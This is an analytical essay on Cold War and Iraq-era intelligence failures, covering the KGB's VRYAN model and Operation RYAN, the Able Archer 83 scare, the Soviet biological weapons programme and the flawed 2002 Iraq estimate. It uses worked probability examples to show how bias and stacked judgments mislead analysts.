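In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States without a computer model. The Politburo approved the project. Military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly choosing the military, political and economic factors that they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

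The model was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of that. The experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike with a score of 60, but preferred 70 to allow a margin. They regarded 40 as the critical threshold. The Politburo reportedly received the results monthly.

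At first some in the KGB expected technical progress to raise the Soviet score, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military chiefs were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board also reports a claim, its source redacted, that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. The Board found no sign that the model was connected to any military plan.

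The KGB's model measured what Soviet writers called the "correlation of forces", which covered social and historical trends as well as arms. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA's history centre, reports that in early 1981 the KGB used a several-year-old computer program to estimate world trends and concluded that the United States was winning the Cold War. Fischer calls the result "more of a long-range forecast than a storm warning". Soviet leaders nevertheless put their intelligence services on alert that spring.

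### How a low score became a warning

The KGB's computer program compared Soviet and American strength, but the analysts had already assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority.

The score may well have been right about the direction of change. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and technocrats correctly told Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, that it would keep falling behind. But a country can fall behind without its rival wanting a war, so a score of 45 was not evidence of what anyone in Washington intended.

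The designers also had to choose how much weight to give each element. The individual elements remain secret, but an invented index with only two parts shows how much the weights matter. In this example, Soviet heavy industry and armed forces are 80 percent as strong as the American ones, and Soviet electronics and finance are 20 percent as strong. If the designers put two-thirds of the weight on industry and arms, the Soviet score is 60, which the KGB considered safe. If they put one-third on industry and arms, the score is 40, the critical threshold. Designers who already fear an attack are likely to give more weight to whatever frightens them, and the score will then seem to confirm their fear.

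Having 40,000 elements doesn't solve this, because averaging reduces independent errors but not a bias shared by all the elements. If each element had an independent error of about 50 percent, and all had equal weight, the average would be off by about a quarter of one percent. But if the specialists consistently rated Soviet strength 10 percent too low, a true score of 50 would come out as 45, however many elements they used.

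Fixing the United States at 100 also meant that the Soviet score could fall while Soviet power grew. If Soviet power grew by 2 percent a year and American power by 4 percent, a Soviet score of 60 would fall to 45 in about fifteen years, even though the Soviet Union might be better able to retaliate than before. A reader who saw only the score could not distinguish this from a Soviet collapse.

Finally, the KGB had no basis for choosing a threshold of 40 over 30 or 50, because no nuclear power had ever launched a surprise attack on another. It could have partly tested the model against 1961, when the American lead in long-range nuclear weapons was far greater than in 1984 and the United States did not attack. The Board mentions no attempt to do this.

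The choice of measure also mattered. American analysts ran their own simulations to approximate what Soviet planners might have seen. They found that after a surprise American attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about 1,500 warheads, a quarter of the 6,100 they needed for their wartime objectives. That looks like a disastrous shortfall to a planner who wants to fight a nuclear war, but an American president considering an attack would have had to expect about 1,500 warheads in return.

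The Board suspected that Soviet leaders found the model persuasive because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. Under Soviet military doctrine, the side that launched its nuclear weapons first had a great advantage, so a false warning could have been very dangerous. But the Board admitted it was "not clear" how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking. In 1988, the US intelligence agencies wrote that the model's results had possibly added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

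### Collecting signs of an attack

The model could at best show that conditions favoured an attack. The KGB needed reports from abroad to learn whether one was coming, and in May 1981 Andropov told a conference of its officers to get them. According to the text of his speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group that obtains secret documents, their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". The collection effort became known as Operation RYAN, although American documents often call both the model and the collection VRYAN. In his order, Andropov made missing a real attack the worst possible failure and mentioned no penalty for a false alarm.

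In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station a list of twenty tasks. Officers were to find out where the British government would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held, and what the heads of churches and banks were doing. They had to report every two weeks even if they had learned nothing new.

By the mid-1980s, the KGB's list had grown to 292 indicators. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents the list among translated papers from the Stasi, the East German security ministry. The indicators covered politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy, and included activity in the White House car park and the handling of important documents at the US National Archives. Fischer points out that some, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle in large numbers, reflected how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led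 alliance, would itself prepare for war. He suggests that the KGB was reusing lessons from Hitler's surprise invasion in 1941, when armies needed weeks to mobilise.

Jones thinks the full catalogue makes the operation look more rational than the short lists published earlier. Soviet observers had, for example, identified the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. But even sensible indicators produce false alarms when there are enough of them. By 1986 East German intelligence said it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, to varying degrees. Suppose each had a 2 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight for innocent reasons, independently of the rest. Officers would see four or five in a typical fortnight and none in only about one fortnight in a hundred.

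Somebody therefore had to decide how many signs, and which ones, would mean war. According to Fischer, neither service seems to have ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights, and he found no agreed threshold for a warning. The KGB had, however, put precise weights on 40,000 measures of national strength.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, said that officers had to send alarming information even when they doubted it. By his account, the reports alarmed headquarters, which then asked for more.

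Several incidents in the Board's study fit his description. In March 1984 the head of the London station ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. The station had taken the story from a British newspaper, but sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. When the station passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters praised it as especially interesting. KGB officers customarily left out their sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell that some of this intelligence had come from the news media.

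Alarming reports carry almost no information when stations send them because headquarters keeps asking. Suppose an analyst in Moscow puts the chance of an American attack at 1 percent, then receives five independent alarming reports. If each is three times as likely when an attack is coming as when it is not, together they should raise the probability to about 71 percent. But if pressure from headquarters means the station would find something alarming 95 percent of the time before an attack and 90 percent of the time otherwise, the five reports should raise it only to about 1.3 percent. To work this out, the analyst would have to know how the station chose what to send. Neither a computer model nor a language model, which may simply repeat what it is fed, can recover that from the reports alone.

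### Doubts inside the operation

None of the London officers who worked on political reporting for the operation believed an attack was imminent. Two of them told the head of station that Moscow was mistaken, and thought the station's own alarmist reports might be partly to blame. They kept reporting, though the station often missed its fortnightly deadline and Moscow had to send reminders.

Senior officials had doubts too. In August 1984, Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, that the indicators needed to be revised and made more precise. He also worried about "the problem of not getting deceived". Wolf added a note to the record of the meeting, stressing that the services must keep checking whether a development really amounted to a crisis. In his memoirs he called the work "a burdensome waste of time", but said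 that nobody could discuss such orders.

Wolf also doubted the computers, writing that past experience showed a danger that Soviet plans for using them would never be carried out. The KGB had just told the East Germans that it was revising its plans to obtain "reliably working technology", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a mature system that had been sending the Politburo monthly scores for years. There may have been more than one system. According to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, Gordievsky reported a large model at the Ministry of Defence that assigned numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors. The Board's informants described a KGB model, but they and Gordievsky may have heard about the same machine.

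The work continued despite these doubts. In 1984 the KGB created 300 posts for the operation and filled 50 of them with officers who watched for warning signs around the clock. In 1985 the Stasi made detecting a surprise attack its absolute priority. The Board thought that the KGB's interest was fading by then. It reports that when a visitor from London raised the subject in Moscow in January 1985, a senior friend replied with an expletive. Fischer replies that Gordievsky, the source for much of this, had lost access to the cable traffic, and that the operation was expanding. The operation could have expanded while interest faded, since an office can hire more people after its officers have stopped believing in its task. The monthly reports continued until at least April 1989, even after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles.

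### Able Archer and the dispute over the war scare

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year they used a new message format and simulated moving through each stage of alert. Relations with Moscow were already very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and American missiles that could reach Soviet territory in minutes were about to arrive in West Germany.

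Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland reacted by going on heightened alert. Most flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Gordievsky said that KGB stations in Western Europe also received urgent telegrams on 8 or 9 November reporting a nonexistent alert at American bases. The telegrams implied that one possible explanation for the alert was the countdown to a first strike.

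The Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviet Union, although it could not tell how much. It thought the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". It acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale Soviet preparations for war. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, had advised against raising American readiness in response to the Soviet alert. The Board considered his decision fortunate, but he made it without knowing what the alert might mean.

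The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that there was no near-disaster in November 1983. Operation RYAN, he writes, was "nowhere near operational" at the time and so could not have raised the alarm. Most of the case for a near-war consists of four versions of Gordievsky's recollections, according to Miles, and none of the documents that Gordievsky smuggled out links RYAN to the Able Archer exercise. Soviet memoirs discuss the Korean airliner at length but don't mention Able Archer. Miles also notes that the historians who have used Eastern European archives most are the most sceptical. American documents can show that some Americans thought Moscow was frightened, but that is weak evidence of what Moscow thought.

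Some of the Stasi papers support him. On 7 November, the day the exercise began, an East German general sent a colleague a summary of recent talks with Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence. Kryuchkov had told the East Germans that work on detecting a surprise attack was continuing but that there had been no central decisions yet. Andropov had said in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without good reason.

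The National Security Archive, however, has published Soviet evidence that does not depend on Gordievsky. Just after the exercise, Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, warned in the newspaper *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for an attack. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit went on combat alert and that the chief of the general staff followed the exercise constantly. Ustinov had reasons to exaggerate in public, and Yesin was speaking long afterwards. The Archive concedes that there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

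The evidence is consistent with a real but limited fear of attack. Some Soviet leaders thought one was possible, and commanders took precautions in case it came under cover of an exercise. Officers in London were already collecting indicators, as the instructions of February 1983 show. But the KGB did not set up its central watch staff until 1984, and the East Germans did not begin systematic work until 1985. A count of indicators is therefore unlikely to have caused the alert, and there is even less evidence connecting the alert to the VRYAN score.

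### The American estimates of 1984

American analysts first dealt with the war scare in a national estimate in May 1984, six months after Able Archer. They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They said the talk of war was mainly propaganda meant to discredit American policy and stir up the peace movement. In August they repeated the judgment almost word for word.

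The analysts had little evidence for such confidence. In the May estimate, they admitted that they knew too little about the Soviet leaders' outlook and decision-making. They had also been unable to examine in detail how Soviet officers might have interpreted recent NATO exercises. The Board found that the analysts had explained away facts that did not fit by giving each unusual Soviet action its own ordinary purpose. Explanations that are each plausible may be much less plausible together, as with the forecasts of individual Soviet weapons.

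The analysts also drew conclusions from the absence of warning signs. They reasoned that if Soviet leaders had really feared an attack, the whole Soviet military would have gone on alert. But when they had no information about a unit's readiness, they apparently assumed it had not changed. In 1960 American estimators had made the opposite mistake about Soviet missiles, giving no weight to missing evidence. American warning systems in 1984 looked for preparations made a month or two before a war, and could easily miss slower changes in the economy and civil defence.

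Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. He was mirror-imaging, judging their fears by his own inside knowledge of American intentions, which they did not have.

CIA director William Casey gave Reagan a different view in June 1984. His warning staff had listed Soviet measures that went back further than the May estimate and were expensive. The army had stopped lending trucks and men for the harvest, factories had switched from tractors to tanks, and conscripts were serving longer. Casey argued that a government putting on a show would be less likely to accept such costs. According to McFarlane, Reagan called the list "really scary", but the August estimate did not change the official position.

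Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the May estimate, still defended it in 2003, saying the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans". Miles finds that this view reflected a broad consensus among American intelligence officers. If it is right, the analysts reached roughly the correct answer, but they were still far too certain given how little they knew about Soviet leaders. They might also have underestimated the danger from NATO's exercises, which could look threatening in Moscow even if they weren't meant to.

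The agencies' view shifted after Gordievsky's escape to Britain in 1985 and further reporting on the model in 1987. In 1988 they accepted that some Soviet leaders had seen an increased threat of war, but they put this conclusion in a tightly restricted annex to an estimate about Soviet intelligence. The more widely read estimate on nuclear forces, issued that December, repeated their earlier doubts.

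### Weighing the cost of rejecting the truth

The Board wanted the agencies to set out each major explanation of the war scare in full, rather than adopt the Board's own. They would give each explanation two weights, a rough probability and the risk to the United States of rejecting it if it was true. For 1984, the Board suggested three explanations, shown below with invented numbers because it gave none.

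| Explanation of Soviet behaviour | Probability | Harm if true but rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to slow the American build-up | 55% | 1 | 0.55 |
| A power struggle in which leaders exaggerated the threat | 30% | 2 | 0.60 |
| Real fear of an American first strike | 15% | 20 | 3.00 |

An analyst who has to choose one explanation will choose propaganda. A president who sees the whole table will also want to know what can easily be done in case the fear is real, such as making exercises less provocative. The Board accepted that an analyst in 1984 might reasonably have considered real fear the least likely explanation, but objected that the estimates included no warning about what would follow if that judgment was wrong.

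The method keeps probability and harm separate, while a worst-case estimate mixes them. The Board said explicitly that it did not want more dissents or competing teams like Team B. It also endorsed an earlier panel's proposal that every estimate list future events that would change its conclusions, so that readers would know when to reconsider them.

A large enough harm can still outweigh everything else in the table, even at a low probability. A KGB analyst could have given an American attack one chance in a hundred and a harm of 10,000, and concluded that nothing else mattered. The table therefore needs another column for the harm of acting on a false explanation. The Board did consider this harm for the American side, and judged that mistakenly believing Moscow was afraid was unlikely to have led to actions that raised the risk of war. The KGB's situation was different, because arming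 aircraft against an attack that wasn't coming could have helped start a war.

The study does not test the method. It expresses doubt that any simple reorganisation would lead analysts to use it, and suggests that they would do so only if policymakers refused to "accept anything less".

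## Soviet biological weapons and Iraq: one programme missed, one imagined

While the KGB was watching for signs of an American nuclear attack, the Soviet Union was running a secret biological weapons programme that Western governments badly underestimated. They learned its real size from two defectors, who arrived in 1989 and 1992. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake, telling their government that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq had destroyed those weapons and ended that programme years earlier.

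### Weapons work under civilian cover

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, came into force in 1975 with no system of inspections, so each member had to judge from outside whether the others were complying. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 research institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The civilian sites worked under cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and Biopreparat, a supposedly commercial pharmaceutical organisation.

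Western governments did suspect a violation. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which had a military laboratory. American officials suspected an accident there, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible for years. Even analysts who were sure the laboratory was to blame had learned about only one site and could not work out from the outbreak how many others there were.

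Satellites couldn't fill the gap as they had with missile complexes, which had a recognisable layout. A plant that grows microbes for weapons can look much like one that grows them for vaccines, and a photograph doesn't show how the staff intend to use the product.

The gap closed in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British intelligence checked his identity, flew him to England within hours and questioned him over several years. Wright's Guardian obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), says he described a network of secret laboratories with several thousand scientists and technicians. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992. His memoir, *Biohazard*, calls the programme the largest and most advanced in the world and describes stockpiles measured in tons.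 Those quantities are his claim, but the evidence for the programme's existence and broad scale doesn't depend on him alone. Both men had held senior posts, they defected three years apart, and Soviet documents have since supported the main point. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports on papers in which Soviet leaders debated the cover-up while the United States and Britain were protesting to them about the programme.

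### Did American deception encourage the programme?

The Soviet programme may itself owe something to a mistaken estimate. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans were continuing their work in secret. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had encouraged this belief. Dmitri Polyakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the United States. American intelligence allegedly used channels that Moscow trusted to pass on false reports that the American programme was continuing.

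Garthoff had written estimates for the CIA and was well placed to hear of such an operation, so his account is reasonable evidence that one took place, but much weaker evidence that it had any effect. Showing an effect would require evidence that the false reports reached the people who approved the Soviet expansion and changed their decision. The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons for decades before 1969, so the deception cannot have started the programme. Soviet officials were themselves cheating, so mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival behaves as you do, could have led them to suspect the Americans even without the deception.

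Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and came home convinced that the United States had no biological weapons. If Garthoff is right, American intelligence had used deception to encourage Moscow to overestimate American capabilities, and Moscow had responded with a build-up that American intelligence then underestimated. Because Moscow hid the build-up, American intelligence would have had trouble noticing what its deception had caused.

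### Iraq and the surprise of 1991

In November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the war they found that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) describes a similar error over biological weapons. The agencies had thought that Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later admitted to producing 30,165 litres.

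That admission, which concerned the period before the Gulf War, followed the defection in August 1995 of Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the American-led invasion of 2003, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had probably destroyed its remaining biological agent soon after the Gulf War. Iraq kept one large biological plant until United Nations inspectors demolished it, which they had done by the end of 1996. By the time analysts received some of their best evidence of Iraqi deception, therefore, Iraq had little left to hide.

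American intelligence agencies did not immediately go from underestimating weapons programmes to overestimating them. In 1997 they judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the material for a bomb, and admitted they could not tell whether Iraq had started. Inspectors left Iraq in 1998, which removed the best source of information and gave Iraq a chance to resume work. In December 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps towards a new nuclear programme. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, the American consensus in early 2002 was that war and inspections had destroyed most of Iraq's weapons capacity. The agencies had no direct evidence that any chemical or biological weapons remained, though they thought some might.

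The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 was far more definite, stating that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons and "is reconstituting" its nuclear programme. During 2002 analysts had worried about underestimating Iraq again, as they had in 1991, so overcorrection is part of the explanation. It also fits some of the swings in the Soviet estimates. But analysts had had this worry about Iraq for a decade without raising their estimates this far. They did so when two pieces of evidence seemed to confirm their fear: a shipment of metal tubes and the stories of an Iraqi engineer.

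### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. They obtained samples when a shipment was seized on its way to Iraq. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and were more likely to be bodies for small artillery rockets.

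The CIA drew confidence from the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons, who said that the tubes would make poor rockets. But the tubes had the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those Iraq had used in its 81-millimetre rockets and had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy had published those dimensions in August 2001. The centre had not looked them up, and its two main rocket analysts told the WMD Commission that they hadn't known the figures.

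CIA analysts also passed up chances to find out what the tubes were for. The Iraqi rocket was a copy of an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. In September 2002 the agency rejected the idea on the grounds that the tubes were for centrifuges, which was the point in dispute. When it had the tubes tested, it did not invite the Department of Energy to take part. An analyst explained to the Senate Intelligence Committee that the CIA was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove", according to the committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

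The estimate also treated the tubes' price, up to $17.50 each, as a sign of how much Iraq wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a less exacting version. CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) analysts thought that nobody would demand such precise manufacture for a cheap rocket. The Iraqis later told the Iraq Survey Group that their rockets were inaccurate, that the head of the weapons industry was demanding quick results, and that frightened engineers had tightened the specifications in the hope that it would help, or at least make them look as if they were doing something. The Survey Group found some inconsistencies, since Iraq was also accepting cruder home-made tubes for the same rockets. It still judged that rockets explained the purchase best, and it found no sign of a centrifuge design that would have used the tubes.

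All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be made into centrifuges, and many analysts considered that question instead of what Iraq meant to do with them. In the October estimate, most agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the whole conclusion, while the Department of Energy dissented only about the tubes. It accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its programme on other evidence, including reports of uranium purchases in Niger that turned out to be based on forged documents. The department's analyst later told the commission that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding the programme.

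### Curveball

The October estimate's claims about biological weapons depended mainly on one source, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The service gave the DIA summaries of its interviews with him but would not let the Americans deal with him directly. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA circulated almost 100 of his reports.

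Nobody in that chain took responsibility for checking him. The DIA's collectors called themselves a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether the reports were credible. The analysts decided they were, because the reports were technically detailed and a country trying to evade inspectors might well build mobile laboratories. Those reasons showed only that the story was possible, since a chemical engineer could give a detailed and plausible account without ever having seen such a laboratory.

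The agencies' wording became more certain as the reports accumulated. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, and warned that they could not confirm it. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators that "we know" Iraq had mobile production units. Three other sources, with one report each, seemed to support the story. One of them later recanted. The DIA had already declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but it didn't withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July.

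Some warnings concerned Curveball himself. The only American official who met him before the war, in May 2000, noticed that he was hungover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had kept Americans away partly on the grounds that he spoke none. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, a CIA officer said he had warned Tenet by telephone not to rely on the source, and that Tenet had answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet did not recall the warning. The CIA withdrew the reports as fabrications in May 2004. American forces had found two trailers in Iraq with parts that Curveball said he recognised, but the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

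The case of Pasechnik helps explain why analysts believed Curveball. Pasechnik was also an unknown scientist who described a hidden biological weapons industry that satellites had missed, and he was right. But British intelligence had verified who Pasechnik was and could question him for years, and a second senior defector then told much the same story. The Americans had almost none of these checks for Curveball. British intelligence also had trouble with its sources on Iraq. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, a review of Britain's official inquiry into the war, highlights an agent who described glass spheres full of poison gas. MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, thought the agent credible, but noted that the spheres closely resembled a weapon in the film *The Rock*.

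### What finding nothing should do to an estimate

Despite the tubes and Curveball, the agencies had very little direct evidence of Iraqi weapons. The October estimate said they were probably seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because Iraq hid them so well. The Senate Intelligence Committee objected that this invited readers to imagine programmes larger than the ones described. The estimate did not tell readers that the analysts could not distinguish a hidden programme from a dormant one.

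Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, shows how much an empty search ought to matter. Suppose an analyst gives Iraq an 80 percent chance of having an active weapons programme. Inspectors then visit the suspected sites and find nothing. If there is no programme, they were certain to find nothing. If there is a programme, suppose it is hidden so well that they would miss it nine times in ten. The revised probability is

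(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 1.00) = 0.72 / 0.92, or about 78 percent.

The inspectors' failure to find anything barely changes the estimate, so the analysts were right that a few empty sites would not clear a skilled deceiver. The table shows the results for other levels of concealment, each with a starting estimate of 80 percent.

| Chance that a search misses a real programme | Probability after one empty search | After five independent empty searches |
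|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79.8% | 79% |
| 90% | 78% | 70% |
| 50% | 67% | 11% |
| 20% | 44% | about 0.1% |

The last column overstates how much repeated searches should lower the estimate, because a hiding place that defeats one search will often defeat the next. But none of the revised probabilities is above the analyst's initial 80 percent, and better concealment cannot push one above it. Finding nothing could raise the estimate only if inspectors were more likely to find nothing in a country with weapons than in a country without them. If finding weapons would have made the analyst more confident, finding none has to make the analyst at least slightly less confident.

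Signs of concealment, such as a site bulldozed overnight, can properly raise suspicion. In Iraq, though, the committee found no unambiguous reporting of active programmes or of a vigorous effort to hide them. Analysts assumed both, and used each assumption to explain the lack of evidence for the other.

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and analysts at the CIA and the Army centre likewise called this a cover story. Iraq would probably have said the same thing if the tubes were for centrifuges, so the statement was almost useless as evidence either way. The tubes' dimensions, which matched those of Iraq's existing rocket, were much stronger evidence. Tubes for that rocket were bound to match it, while tubes for a centrifuge would match it only by coincidence or as a deliberate disguise. If the chance of a match in the centrifuge case was one in twenty, an analyst who began 80 percent confident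 that the tubes were for centrifuges should have dropped to about 17 percent. An analyst who thought disguise likely, and put the chance at one in two, would have dropped only to 67 percent.

The same reasoning limits what critics can claim. Several Iraqis told American intelligence before the war that the weapons were gone, and collectors tended to dismiss them as ignorant or as repeating the official line. A paper from Brookings, another Washington research institute, argues that there was little reason to believe them. An Iraqi who denied that the weapons existed ran no special risk from Saddam's government, whether or not the denial was true, so the denials were weak evidence. That was a good reason to leave the estimate roughly where it was, but not to raise it or to treat the people who said that Iraq did have weapons as more reliable.

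Iraq's long record of obstructing inspectors was the one piece of evidence analysts had that deserved weight. They assumed that a country with nothing to hide would cooperate. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam wanted sanctions lifted but also wanted to look strong at home and abroad, so he destroyed the weapons while leaving others unsure whether he had. Before the war, one source told American intelligence that Iraq would never admit to being disarmed, because in the Middle East that would be suicide. The WMD Commission thought this source may have come closer to the truth than any other. If an unarmed Iraq would also have obstructed inspectors, the obstruction was much weaker evidence of weapons than it seemed.

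### Judgments stacked on judgments

The October estimate said that Iraq had probably stockpiled between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents, "much of it added in the last year". The Senate Intelligence Committee traced the claim of recent production to two earlier judgments. Analysts had judged that the presence of a type of tanker truck, seen in satellite pictures, might indicate chemical or biological weapons activity. They therefore thought that movements at ammunition depots in the spring of 2002 might be shipments of chemical weapons. If Iraq was already moving such weapons to its forces, they reasoned, it must have resumed making them. The committee called this "layering", meaning building an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, with little new intelligence. It considered layering legitimate as long as analysts carry the doubts forward, which they did not do in this case.

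Small doubts compound quickly. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the truck indicates weapons activity, a 70 percent chance, if so, that the activity is a shipment of chemical munitions, and a 60 percent chance, if that is also true, that the munitions are newly made. The chance that all three judgments are right is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about one in three. An office that treats the earlier judgments as fact and counts only its own doubt will report 60 percent. After the war, imagery analysts concluded that the movements had probably been ordinary maintenance and supply.

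The number of pictures also misled analysts. American satellites photographed suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than twice as often in 2002 as in 2001, and analysts, who did not know how far coverage had increased, mistook much of what they saw for new activity. If trucks visit a depot one day in ten, ten photographs taken on different days will show one visit on average, and twenty-five will show two or three, even though nothing at the depot has changed. Software that counts trucks will make the same mistake unless someone adjusts for the number of photographs.

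Curveball's invented reports of biological weapons also strengthened the estimate that Iraq had chemical ones. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that he and other chemical weapons specialists had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. When Curveball's reports arrived, they reasoned that if Iraq was secretly making biological weapons, it was probably making chemical ones too. A reader of the October estimate could easily have taken its confident chapters on the two programmes for independent findings. Daily briefings for the president had a similar effect, because repeated reports on the same topic looked like further confirmation even when they all came from one source.

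### Was only the certainty wrong?

Defenders of the agencies say that anyone would have reached the same conclusion. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and passed up chances to clear his name. Other countries' services also believed that he had such weapons, and only a handful of his closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to give them up. Both official inquiries accept much of this. The Senate Intelligence Committee called it reasonable to think that Iraq had kept some of its old weapons, but objected that the agencies presented their judgements as facts. The WMD Commission did not fault the original hypothesis either, but concluded that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about how little evidence they had.

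The defence works well for chemical and biological weapons. An analyst in 2002 who gave a 75 percent chance that Iraq had kept some of them, and explained that almost all the evidence was years old, would have been doing good work. A well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong on one in four such judgments, and Iraq could have been one of those. But the actual estimate used the word "has", which expressed no uncertainty.

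The agencies' judgement is harder to defend on Iraq's nuclear programme, where both their conclusion and their confidence in it were poorly founded. Whether the aluminium tubes fitted an Iraqi rocket was a technical question with an available answer. The State Department's intelligence bureau had the same intelligence as the other agencies and saw at most a limited nuclear effort. Without the tubes, the remaining evidence was mostly purchases with innocent uses and scientists who had kept their jobs.

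In a warning about the inquiries, Jervis writes that if invading troops had found the weapons, few people would have cared that the agencies had been too certain or had not examined their assumptions. The same faults may therefore go unnoticed in estimates that turned out right. He is also puzzled that neither the American nor the British agencies reconsidered in the last month before the war, when Saddam was finally cooperating with inspectors, who were still finding no weapons programmes. He guesses that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew the war was coming whatever they wrote, and largely stopped serious work on the question.

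It is still disputed whether officials pushed the agencies towards their conclusion. Both inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. Rovner (2012), a political scientist, disagrees and blames pressure from policymakers for the way the agencies used worst-case scenarios. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the sudden change of tone in October 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The commission's own account falls between the two positions. Analysts told it that they had leaned towards worst-case analysis because American troops would soon face whatever Iraq had. That approach is defensible for planning how to protect troops, but the analysts did not disclose it in the estimate.

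The estimate was also hurried. The drafters circulated a draft on 23 September 2002, discussed it with analysts for one day and had it approved on 1 October, without review by outside experts. A senior official told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". The agencies used none of their formal methods for challenging assumptions. Because almost everyone already agreed, the value of those methods would have depended on who took part.

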